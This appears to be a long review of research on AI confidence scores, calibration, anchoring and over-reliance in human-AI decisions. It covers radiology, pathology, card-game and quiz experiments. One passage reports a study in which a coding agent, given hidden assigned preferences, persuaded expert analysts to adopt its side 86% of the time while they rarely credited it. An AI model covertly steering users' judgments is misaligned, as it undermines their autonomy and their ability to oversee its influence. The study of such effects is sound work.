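If a program's scores are too high, a developer can correct them without retraining the program. One method, isotonic regression, uses cases with known answers to replace each raw score with the frequency observed among cases with similar scores. A raw 95% might become 80%. The corrected scores keep the cases in the same order, apart from ties, so calibration improves while discrimination stays nearly the same.

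*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration by itself. Participants saw the predicted probability of an event, which is slightly different from a model's confidence in a recommendation. In one task, 150 people saw a chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the model's probability that the borrower would repay, and could then revise their rating. Correcting the calibration reduced the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from about 9 points to under 1 in the rain task, and from about 6 points to under 1 in the loan task.

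Calibrating the probabilities made hardly any difference to what people did. Their decisions tracked the displayed probabilities about as closely after the correction as before it, and they reported similar trust in both versions. But Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the probabilities and the decisions, which could not have shown the main benefit of calibration. A correlation stays the same if every probability is ten points too high, so it shows whether people cancel more often when the forecast is worse, but not whether they cancel at the right level of risk. That level matters to the doctor whose program moved from the clinic to the hospital, where a displayed 87% meant an actual probability of only 43%.

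Nizri and colleagues had more success with a display that exaggerated the calibrated probabilities. People tend to treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. If they treat a stated 90% as 80%, a program can display 90% when the true chance is 80%. Decisions followed the exaggerated figures more closely than the accurate ones in both tasks. But the experiment did not test whether those decisions were better, and the exaggerated figures would mislead a person who later learned to read probabilities correctly. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which overstating a model's confidence improved people's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues consider overstating confidence risky where decisions are hard or the stakes are high, because their participants readily gave in to confident mistakes.

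### When the person and the model disagree

A confidence score can be well calibrated and discriminate well but still be of no use to a particular doctor. If she and the program agree, the score may make her more or less certain, but she will usually give the same answer. The score can change her decision mainly when they disagree, and a score that is well calibrated over all cases may not be well calibrated on those.

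Suppose the program gives 100 wrists a score of 60% and another 100 a score of 90%, and a doctor judges all 200 without seeing its output.

| Model's score | Right on all wrists | Right where the doctor agrees | Right where she disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 44 of 60 (73%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 84 of 85 (99%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

Both scores are exactly calibrated, so the program is more likely to be right when it gives the higher one. But when the doctor disagrees with the program, it is right 40% of the time at either score. She should therefore keep her own answer whenever they disagree, and a display that persuades her to switch at 90% will make her decisions worse.

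This can happen because the program's good record at 90% confidence comes mostly from easy wrists, which the doctor also gets right. Unusual cases make up a larger share of the remaining wrists. In a child's wrist, for example, the program might mistake the growing part of the bone for a fracture line with very high confidence, while the doctor recognizes it at once.

The table describes an extreme case. If the doctor and the program used independent evidence, the score would still be informative when they disagreed. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and half the wrists are fractured. When they disagreed, the program would be right 79% of the time if its score was 90%, and 39% of the time if its score was 60%. She should switch to the program's answer only in the first case. The score's usefulness therefore depends on how far the program's errors overlap with hers, which the program's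 own test results don't measure.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 matches between teams of experienced quiz players, with each team assisted by two AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw each system's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's reported confidence to choose an answer worked little better than chance. In one round, a team correctly answered "nitrogen". One of its systems agreed with 87% confidence, while the other answered "carbon" with 93%.

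Several features of the matches may have made the scores less informative than usual. Competitors built the 16 systems separately, and the systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so a score of 90% from one was not comparable with 90% from another. The organizers chose questions that were hard for both people and machines. The systems also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. Because every team saw the scores, we can infer from the result how little information they contained, but not how much they influenced the players.

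In the published version of the paper, Gor and colleagues also report that under-reliance reached 60.7% when one of the AI suggestions matched a team's wrong first answer. They attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But when one system agrees with a team's first answer and the other disagrees, that answer has two opinions for it and one against. If the team can't tell from the scores which system to believe, keeping the answer is reasonable, even though it was wrong in these cases.

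In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game to test the same problem under more controlled conditions. Players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Each player saw 21 cards from the pile, made a first guess and stated how confident they were that the drawn card was red. They then saw the model's numerical score for the chance of red and could revise both answers. The scores were calibrated by design across the 24 rounds, so when the score was about 69%, the drawn card was red about 69% of the time.

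The experiment varied what the researchers call alignment. A player's confidence and the model's are aligned if red never becomes less likely when either or both become more confident in red. The alignment error is the largest drop in the frequency of red from a pair of lower confidences to a pair of higher ones. If red came up 55% of the time when the player and the model both put it at 60%, but only 35% when both put it at 80%, the alignment error would be at least 0.20. A player who sensibly gives more weight to higher numbers would then do worse on the rounds where both numbers were high.

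To vary alignment, the game revealed different cards to different groups. One group saw a fair sample of the pile. A second group saw a sample that erred in the same direction as the model. For example, if the pile held more red cards than the model's score implied, these players saw too few red cards, so their sample seemed to support the model's score when it was inaccurate. A third group saw a sample that erred in the opposite direction. The alignment error was 0.06 with the fair sample, 0.20 when the sample and model erred in the same direction, and 0.10 when they erred in opposite directions.

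The equally calibrated scores did not help the groups equally. In rounds where a player's first guess was the worse bet given the true mix of the pile, players in the two better aligned groups switched to the better bet after seeing the score at least 15 percentage points more often than those whose errors coincided with the model's. Part of this difference may come from the cards, because the groups saw evidence of different quality and were wrong about different piles.

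A fourth group avoids that difficulty. These players saw cards biased in the same way as those shown to the group with coinciding errors, but the researchers had corrected the model's scores using data from 302 other people. The correction, called multicalibration, aims to make outcomes scored at 80% occur 80% of the time, both among confident players and among unsure ones. It reduced the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. Players ended with the better bet about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been the worse bet or the better one, but the statistical support was strong only when it had been the better one. The direction of the results agrees with the theory, but the practical gain was small.

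Before deciding to show a score, a hospital can run a simpler check using X-rays with known answers that its own doctors have judged unaided. For each level of the program's score, the hospital calculates how often the program was right when it disagreed with a doctor. If that rate hardly changes between low and high scores, showing the score gives doctors a reason to switch that the evidence does not support. The check has to be repeated for different users, because a score that is useless to a specialist may help a trainee who makes different mistakes.

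### Confidence that spreads from model to person

A score can also change how sure people are of their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, in three rounds of 40 cases. Participants worked alone in the first and last rounds. In the middle round, they recorded a judgment and their confidence in it before seeing a model's recommendation and numerical confidence score. The model was right 80% of the time in that round, and its scores averaged 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

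In the middle round, people stated their confidence in their first judgment on each case before seeing the model's confidence score. Even so, their average confidence moved closer to the model's average. The gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations, and in the last round, without the model, it was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Some people who had been more confident than the model became less so, which suggests that working with it did not simply make everyone more confident. The effect was weaker among those who learned after each case whether they had been right, and in their last round the gap no longer differed reliably from its starting level.

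For most participants, moving toward the model's confidence was unhelpful. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 were already more confident than their accuracy warranted but less confident than the model. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 72% sure of herself becomes worse calibrated if her confidence rises to 78% and her accuracy stays the same. Among the 90 people who received the model's output as advice and made the final decision themselves, those with worse calibrated self-confidence more often kept a wrong first judgment when the model was right. They were also somewhat less likely to abandon a correct first judgment when the model was wrong, but their final accuracy was lower overall. These are correlations, so some other difference between people could explain them. They do raise the possibility that a confident model makes people surer of themselves and therefore less willing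 to take its advice.

People's confidence in their final answers moved even closer to the model's. Among those who received advice, the average gap was about 8 points for first judgments and 3 points for final ones. Much of this shift may be justified, since a person who adopts the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time has good reason to be about 80% sure. This reasoning does not apply to a first judgment made without the model.

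Li and colleagues had no group that went through the three rounds without seeing scores, or that saw only the recommendations. Practice or the model's recommendations could therefore explain some of the change, although participants' accuracy stayed about the same from round to round. If the scores caused the change, hiding the score for each new X-ray until the doctor has answered would keep that score from affecting her first judgment, but she would still make that judgment with a level of confidence she had picked up from the model on earlier cases.

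## Showing the score before or after a first judgment

Few experiments have directly compared showing a model's recommendation before and after a person's first judgment, and only some of those included a confidence score. In those that did, researchers delayed the score together with the recommendation. The others delayed a recommendation that had no score, so they can show the effect of judging before seeing a model's answer, but not whether people anchor on its confidence. In some settings, judging first made people agree with the model less often, but it has not reliably made their decisions more accurate.

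### Delaying the recommendation and the score together

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to the doctor's situation. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings, they recorded whether it was present, how likely it was from 0% to 100%, and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. A program gave each finding a numerical confidence score and, as its recommendation, put a red triangle, or flag, beside every finding it scored at 60% or more.

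Eleven radiologists saw the image, the scores and the flags at once. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis of the whole image, clicked a button to reveal the output and could then revise their answers. The researchers took the majority opinion of 10 to 13 expert radiologists as the correct answer. They favoured images on which those experts had disagreed. Only about 7% of the possible findings were present.

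| | One-step display | Two-step display |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis agreed with the program | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist identified a finding the program had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Radiologist identified a finding the program had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in identification at the 60% threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Correct where the program was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct where the program was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
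| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

*Only findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

The overall gap in agreement looks small partly because the program left 89% of the findings unflagged, and radiologists in both groups rarely identified those. Among flagged findings, the gap was six percentage points. Either gap could be due to chance. The p-values were 0.04 overall and 0.07 for flagged findings, but they came from one-sided tests for more agreement in the one-step group. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual threshold of 0.05.

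The jump at the threshold is stronger evidence. When the program scored a finding between 55% and 59%, radiologists identified it 20% of the time in the one-step group and 25% in the two-step group. When the score was between 60% and 65%, which triggered a flag, they identified it 48% of the time in the one-step group and 40% in the two-step group. In a regression across all scores, the estimated jump was 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

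This result is stronger evidence of anchoring on the flag than on the score. The radiologists could see the exact score, so the flag added no information. If they had anchored only on the score, they would have identified findings more often as it rose, but without a sudden jump at 60%.

The 11-point jump in the two-step group is harder to interpret, because those radiologists rarely revised a diagnosis after seeing the output. The findings just above the threshold may have been easier to see than those just below it. Both groups read the same images, so the 13-point difference between their jumps is a better estimate of what an early flag added.

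The radiologists' own likelihood estimates show little sign of anchoring on the program's score. When a radiologist identified a finding the program had flagged, her estimate differed from the score by an average of 15 points in the one-step group and 16 in the two-step group. For findings she identified without a flag, the average differences were 33 and 35 points. If the radiologists had anchored on the scores, the one-step group's estimates should have been clearly closer to them than the two-step group's. However, this comparison leaves out findings that radiologists judged absent, because the scale started at 0% and the researchers couldn't tell whether someone who left it there meant zero or had skipped the question.

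The early flag also seems to have mattered mostly for non-critical findings. Radiologists identified 76% of flagged non-critical findings in the one-step group and 65% in the two-step group. For flagged critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have put more effort into the critical diagnoses. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so the difference needs a separate test.

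#### Accuracy, time and second opinions

The accuracy figures in the table imply an over-reliance rate of 38% and an under-reliance rate of 4% in the one-step group, compared with 34% and 6% in the two-step group. This is consistent with judging first making people follow a program less, whether it is right or wrong. But the standard errors for accuracy on the program's mistakes were 2 points in the one-step group and 4 in the two-step group, so the difference in over-reliance could easily be due to chance.

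Across all findings, radiologists were right 91% of the time with the one-step display and 90% with the two-step display, while the program alone was right 94% of the time. Accuracy is a weak measure here because so few findings were present that marking every one absent would have been right 93% of the time. A more useful measure is the share of findings marked present that really were present, which was 42% in the one-step group, 39% in the two-step group and 52% for the program. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

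Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in agreement. They balanced the groups for experience, but five of the 24 radiologists due to take part did not complete the study. The researchers didn't measure how the one-step group diagnosed without the program, so the eight people in the two-step group may have been less inclined to agree with the program from the start. With so few participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction.

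The first judgment did not noticeably slow the radiologists down. Average times were 189 seconds per image in the one-step group and 191 in the two-step group, but individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so the study could have missed a real difference. The two-step group felt slower, though. Asked whether the program had increased their speed, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group. They also found its output useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the one-step group.

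Seeing the output early may also have had a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure. When radiologists identified a finding the program had not flagged, those in the one-step group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and those in the two-step group 6%. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. Some participants never asked for one, so these averages depend on a few people. Still, an early disagreement may prompt a radiologist to check her answer with a colleague even when she doesn't change it.

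### Inferring reliance without a first judgment

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the two displays in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*. They used the same kind of photograph-sorting task as the 2023 experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, again with three classifiers of different accuracy and a coloured confidence score. Sixty people used the one-step display and 75 used the two-step display.

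| Classifier | Accuracy with the one-step display | Accuracy with the two-step display |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 57% | 56% |
| About as accurate as people | 62% | 61% |
| More accurate than people | 68% | 65% |

Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence that accuracy differed between the two displays for any classifier. They had 20 to 25 people for each combination of classifier and display, so they could have missed a small difference. They also tested the two displays in separate experiments, and only people in the one-step experiment regularly worked through blocks of photographs without help. That practice may have led them to rely less on the colours.

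Accuracy alone doesn't show whether people switched to the classifier's answer equally often in the two experiments. Because people recorded no first judgments with the one-step display, Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate them. They estimated each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty from the photographs that people sorted unaided. The model used these estimates to calculate the chance that a person would have classified a given photograph correctly without help.

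The model then assumes that a person keeps her own answer if it matches the classifier's, and otherwise switches with some probability. When the classifier is right, this gives:

chance of a right final answer = unaided chance + (1 − unaided chance) × probability of switching

Suppose people would be right about half the photographs on their own, but are right 80% of the time when the classifier is right. The formula becomes 0.80 = 0.50 + 0.50 × the probability of switching, so they switch in 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with the classifier. The researchers let this probability vary with the person's confidence, the classifier's confidence and the classifier used.

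The switching inferred for the one-step display followed the same pattern as that observed with the two-step display. People were most likely to adopt the classifier's answer when their own confidence was low and the classifier's was high, and they followed the better classifiers more often. Some of the probabilities of switching differed between the displays.

The formula assumes that a person who sees the photograph and the colours together first forms her own answer and then decides whether to give it up. If a dark square over "dog" leads her to see a dog from the start, she never forms an answer of her own, but the formula still counts the result as switching. Strong anchoring should therefore have produced clearly more switching in the one-step experiment. The similar patterns suggest there was little anchoring, although they can't exclude a small effect.

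Unlike the veterinary radiologists, participants in both experiments learned the correct answer after every photograph, which may explain why the order mattered so little. The feedback let them learn when to follow the colours, and most people already know how well they recognize dogs and chairs. When the researchers simulated a wide range of switching strategies, the average participant's strategy ranked in or near the top 10% for accuracy.

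The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the display influenced those radiologists. In the two-step group, the provisional diagnoses agreed with the program on about 88% of findings. If the one-step group would have agreed equally often without help, its final agreement of 91% implies that its radiologists adopted the program's answer on between a fifth and a quarter of the findings where they would otherwise have disagreed, compared with about 5% in the two-step group. A difference of two percentage points in final agreement may correspond to a large difference in how often radiologists deferred to the program when they disagreed with it. The estimate is sensitive to rounding and assumes the two groups were alike at the start.

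### Delaying advice without a confidence score

In the study most favourable to the two-step display, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date, and another 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Most participants saw a model's numerical risk estimate, which is the model's answer to the question rather than its confidence in an answer. In one of the six conditions, people made their own estimate first, then saw the model's and could revise their own. This two-step display gave the most accurate predictions in both tasks.

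However, it had little room to improve them. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), so a prediction of 50% always scored 0.75. In the defendant task, participants averaged 0.768 and the model 0.803. Because 32% of the defendants in the sample were rearrested or missed court, someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78, more than the average participant. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain from judging first in this study as marginal.

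Averaging may account for some of the gain. If a person estimates the risk at 20% and the model's estimate is 40%, a final answer of 30% cancels part of their errors when the true risk lies between the two. Recording a first estimate gives the person a definite number to average with the model's. A doctor choosing between two answers can't average them, so she might not get the same benefit.

Judging first did not help people recognize which estimates to trust. Green and Chen found that participants in every condition couldn't reliably assess their own accuracy or the model's, and didn't adjust their reliance on the model to its performance. Fogliato and colleagues cite a similar experiment from 2021, in which Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found no anchoring and no difference in accuracy between the two displays.

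#### Asking people to think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the two-step display as a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated model was right about the ingredient in 75% of the meals. The researchers tested three forcing designs, none of which showed a confidence score: a first judgment, a 30-second wait and advice on request.

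The researchers compared the three forcing designs with two one-step displays. One display gave a recommendation with an explanation, and the other added a numerical score only when the model was uncertain. The published results pool the three forcing designs into one group and the two one-step displays into another.

| | No model | One-step displays | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
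| Chose the right ingredient when the model was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance when participants chose which ingredient to replace. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues report no separate figure for the effect of making a first judgment, so its contribution is uncertain. They found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but each participant used only two of them, so they could have missed a sizeable difference.

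The forcing designs helped people when the model was wrong, but barely changed their accuracy across all meals. The model was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures in the table imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the one-step displays and about 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore seem to have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

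Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. For the complete decision, their accuracy when the model was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the other participants. But for the choice of ingredient alone, the two groups gained similar amounts, 21 and 17 percentage points, so it would be premature to conclude that forcing designs help only some users.

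#### An experiment in which over-reliance rose

The most direct recent test found the opposite. For *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people to act as university student support staff. Each participant read about 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated model gave recommendations without confidence scores and was right about 11 of the 15 students (73%). The researchers randomly assigned participants to a one-step or a two-step display, and about half of each group also saw an explanation of the recommendation.

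The abstract reports no evidence that the two-step display reduced over-reliance. The results section reports a statistically significant increase, with a regression coefficient of 0.46 and a p-value of 0.001. This doesn't contradict the abstract, but anyone who read only the abstract would probably think the display had made no difference. A coefficient of 0.46 means that the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation were about 58% higher with the two-step display. If half the one-step group accepted a wrong recommendation, about 61% of the two-step group would have accepted it.

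Agreement with the model across all 15 students also rose, but less clearly, with a coefficient of 0.18 and a p-value of 0.06. Judging first therefore didn't simply make people follow the model more whenever it was right. Final accuracy across both groups was 73%, the same as the model's, while first judgments in the two-step group were 67% accurate. The paper does not compare final accuracy between the displays.

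Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first choice were more open to the model's suggestion. Alternatively, being asked the same question twice, with a conflicting answer on the screen, may have made people suspect that their first answer was wrong. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

The finding is based on only four students, because the model got only those four wrong and every participant saw the same cases. Nearly 300 participants were enough to estimate the effect for those four fairly well, but another four might have given a different result. Participants also had no feedback and nothing at stake. These are good reasons not to assume that a two-step display usually increases over-reliance, but the experiment is still strong evidence that such a display doesn't always reduce it.

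In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi (2025) had people estimate prices with advice from Gemini, a large model that handles both text and images. Performance improved by similar amounts with one-step and two-step displays, and people relied on the advice to a similar degree. The thesis's abstract doesn't mention a confidence score.

### Why the results disagree

How readily people change their minds may be part of the answer. A two-step display lowers agreement with the model only if people abandon a recorded judgment less often than they would have followed the model had they seen its output at the start. The veterinary radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, switched in about 5% of their disagreements with the program, while participants in the student task switched in about 35%. When people switch that often, making a judgment first does little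 to protect them from a wrong recommendation.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model is right:

change in accuracy = share of cases the model gets wrong × gain on those cases − share it gets right × loss on those cases

In the veterinary study, the two-step group was 4 points more accurate when the program was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. If those differences are real, the two-step display improves overall accuracy only when the program is wrong more than a third of the time. If the program were right 94% of the time, the display would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points.

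In the meal task, the forcing designs gained 19 points when the model was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so they would produce a net gain if the model was wrong more than about 21% of the time. The model was wrong 25% of the time, and the net gain across all meals was one point.

These break-even figures are rough, because they come from imprecise estimates and people might behave differently with a better or worse model. They also treat all errors as equally bad. A hospital that considers a missed fracture much worse than an unnecessary follow-up would have to weigh the two separately. But the figures still show why a designer can't assume that reducing over-reliance improves decisions. When a model is very accurate, people who judge first have few of its mistakes to catch and many right answers they might reject.

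### Delaying only the score

No published experiment seems to have shown people a recommendation immediately and held back only its confidence score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest. Participants answered a problem, saw the model's answer and then saw an explanation, and the researchers measured whether they adopted the model's answer after each stage. Replacing the explanation with a score would show what the score adds once people know the recommendation, but the experiment would still need a comparison group that sees the recommendation and score together.

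The available evidence gives conflicting hints about the result. In the veterinary study, the early flag seemed to influence people more than the number beside it. If the same is true of the wrist program, showing "fracture" immediately but delaying "87%" would leave most of the anchoring in place.

Delaying the confidence score could even do harm when the score is low. Suppose the program displays "fracture" for a wrist with only 55% confidence. A doctor who sees both may treat the recommendation as little better than a guess and examine the bone carefully. If she sees only "fracture", she may accept it and record her answer before the score appears. In the income task by Behzad and colleagues, showing numerical scores with the recommendation made people less likely to follow the model's low-confidence mistakes.

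A high score presents the opposite risk, because it can make a wrong recommendation harder to resist. Delaying the score might help the doctor if she was inclined to disagree but would have given in on seeing "fracture, 97%" first. Whether this benefit would outweigh the loss of early warnings depends on how well the score separates right recommendations from wrong ones and how readily she revises her answer. Existing experiments don't measure which effect is larger.

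The table below lists the effects of the two-step display relative to the one-step display.

| Study | What people saw only after a first judgment | Type of score | Effect on over-reliance | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Recommendation and score | Numerical, with a red flag at 60% or above | 34% instead of 38%; could be chance | 90% instead of 91%; no clear difference |
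| Tejeda and colleagues | Recommendation and score | Coloured | Not reported separately | 1 to 3 points lower; no evidence of a difference |
| Green and Chen | Numerical risk estimate | None | Not measured as a rate | Highest of the conditions tested; small gain |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Recommendation and explanation | None, but one of the one-step displays had a numerical score | 48% instead of 64% on the choice of ingredient, for three forcing designs combined | 57% instead of 56%; no clear difference |
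| Spillner and colleagues | Recommendation, with an explanation for about half | None | Odds about 58% higher | Not reported by display |
| Introzzi | Price estimate | None mentioned | Similar reliance overall | Similar |
| No known experiment | Score only | – | Unknown | Unknown |

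## What people do with their own first judgment

A doctor who has recorded "no fracture" may anchor on her own answer and keep it even when the program correctly shows "fracture, 87%". Whether this harms her decisions depends on how often she gives up her first judgments and whether those she gives up are wrong.

### How often people change their answers

In the 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, the eight veterinary radiologists who judged first recorded 10,560 provisional answers. After seeing the program's numerical scores and red flags, they changed 70 of them, equal to about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the program.

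The radiologists probably should have changed their answers more often. Their final answers were 90% accurate, compared with 94% for the program's, and the two still disagreed on 11% of findings. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in each of these disagreements, and the program must have been right in about two-thirds of them.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the radiologists gave their own answers too much weight. Most of the remaining disagreements were findings that a radiologist had marked present and the program had not flagged. A radiologist who would rather report a doubtful finding than miss a disease has a reason to keep such an answer. There were also about four disagreements per image, scattered over a list of 33 findings, and some radiologists may not have gone back through the list.

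Other people switch far more readily. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 laypeople to choose among three diagnoses for each of eight short case descriptions. After each choice, a synthetic voice recommended a diagnosis and gave reasons, but no confidence score. The researchers made the voice contradict the participant in half the cases. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of those cases, but in only 1.2% of the cases where the voice agreed.

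Professional analysts deferred to the model even more often in an October 2026 study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to assess a fictional advisory scheme for farms. Each analyst made four choices of method, such as whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of cost, and then recommended extending or ending the scheme.

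Both options were defensible in every choice. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know that it had an assigned preference. The agent made the best honest case for its side, so the analysts received a recommendation with arguments rather than a confidence score. On the four choices of method, they went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

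Some analysts had stated a preference before an AI agent began to argue. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent opposed them and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the study.

### Why radiologists and analysts differ

The 5% and 60% rates come from very different decisions. A radiologist who gives up a correct diagnosis has made an error, but an analyst who switches from one defensible measure to another may have lost nothing. If she had only a slight preference to begin with, a decent argument is a good reason to switch. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual idea of over-reliance assumes a right answer, which the analysts' choices did not have.

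The final recommendation supports this explanation. By then the analysts had a numerical estimate of the scheme's effect, and the cooperative's board had set a threshold of roughly 3% to 4% for extending it. The agent's preference on the recommendation shifted the analysts' answers by only 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance, compared with 72 points on the choices of method. The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices of method, since its assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

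The agent was also more persuasive than a score beside an X-ray. It argued its case in conversation and wrote the code for the analysis, so going along with it may have been easier. The researchers had deliberately strengthened its preferences to make their influence measurable. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, they warned that the effect may be weaker in everyday work and noted that experts often start an analysis without a settled view and form one along the way. A preference mentioned at the start of a conversation is a weaker commitment than a completed diagnosis.

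Stating a view first may still have given the analysts some protection from the agent's influence. When an analyst had already taken a side, the agent's preference shifted the choice by 53 percentage points, compared with 72 points across all the choices of method. But the coin flip determined only what the agent favoured, not which analysts took a side early, and those who did may have known or cared more about the question. The comparison therefore lends only weak support to the researchers' suggestion, reported in the Chinese news article *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026), that an agent could ask for the user's position first.

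Anthropic's own summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), contrasts these results with the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter. Many of the analysts seem to have shared that assumption, since more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Even if recording a first judgment doesn't protect anyone from anchoring, it lets a researcher see a change of mind that the person may not report.

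### Weighing one's own estimate against the model's

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the model's answer, and researchers can estimate how much weight they give to it and to their own first judgment. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimate these weights in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. Both papers describe the same procedure with 28 trained experts and seem to analyse a single experiment, so their findings are not independent.

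The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with a model's percentage on the screen. The display also marked the cells the model had detected and showed an example of each type, but it gave no confidence score. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second timer. These images blurred after three-quarters of that time, but the experts could still enter an answer after the timer ran out.

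*Stuck on Suggestions* models the final estimate as a weighted sum:

final estimate = constant + a × (expert's first estimate) + b × (model's estimate)

In the expert's final estimate, her own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the model's had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. If her first estimate was 30% and the model's was 50%, the time-pressure weights would make her final estimate one to two percentage points higher, leaving aside the constant.

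The researchers interpret the weight on the model as moderate anchoring. Whether it was too high depends on how accurate the two estimates were. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the model this weight:

best weight on the model = expert's error variance / (expert's error variance + model's error variance)

If the expert's and the model's estimates are equally accurate, the best weight for the model's estimate is 0.5, so 0.41 would mean that the experts gave it slightly too little weight. If the expert's typical error were twice the model's, the best weight would be 0.8. The shift under time pressure could also be sensible, because an estimate made in ten seconds is less reliable and should count for less.

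The weights are a doubtful measure of influence in any case, because the experts did not use a two-step display. Their first estimates were two weeks old, and they looked at each image afresh with the model's estimate already beside it. Estimates made by eye vary, so an expert who thinks a sample is roughly 40% tumour might write 35% in the first round and 45% in the second. If the model's estimate is 45%, she will seem to have adopted it even if she ignored it. In the regression, this random variation lowers the weight on the first estimate and, when the model is reasonably accurate, raises the weight on the model. A group that estimated twice without the model would have shown how large this effect was, but every expert had the model in the second round.

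The paper also reports that in about 7% of the estimates made with the model, an expert started on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing and then followed the model to the wrong side. Some of those changes, too, might have happened without the model. The model's help improved accuracy overall, so it prevented more errors than it caused.

*Stuck on Suggestions* also reports that pathologists relied less on the model when they had more years of experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. By contrast, IT之家 reports that experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence in the Anthropic study. Experience may help more when a pathologist estimates something they have estimated thousands of times than when someone chooses between two acceptable methods.

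### Advice that agrees with a mistake

A first judgment can also change how people treat advice that supports it. Rosbach and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for cases where a person makes an error, the model makes a similar one, and the agreement reinforces the person's error. For example, a doctor who has missed a fracture and then sees the model's output of "no fracture, 90%" has little reason to look again.

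The researchers first found that the further an expert's initial estimate was from the model's, the further the expert's final estimate was from the model's, with a slope of 0.61. They recognize that this alone doesn't show bias, because a person who always moved 39% of the way to the model's estimate would produce the same slope.

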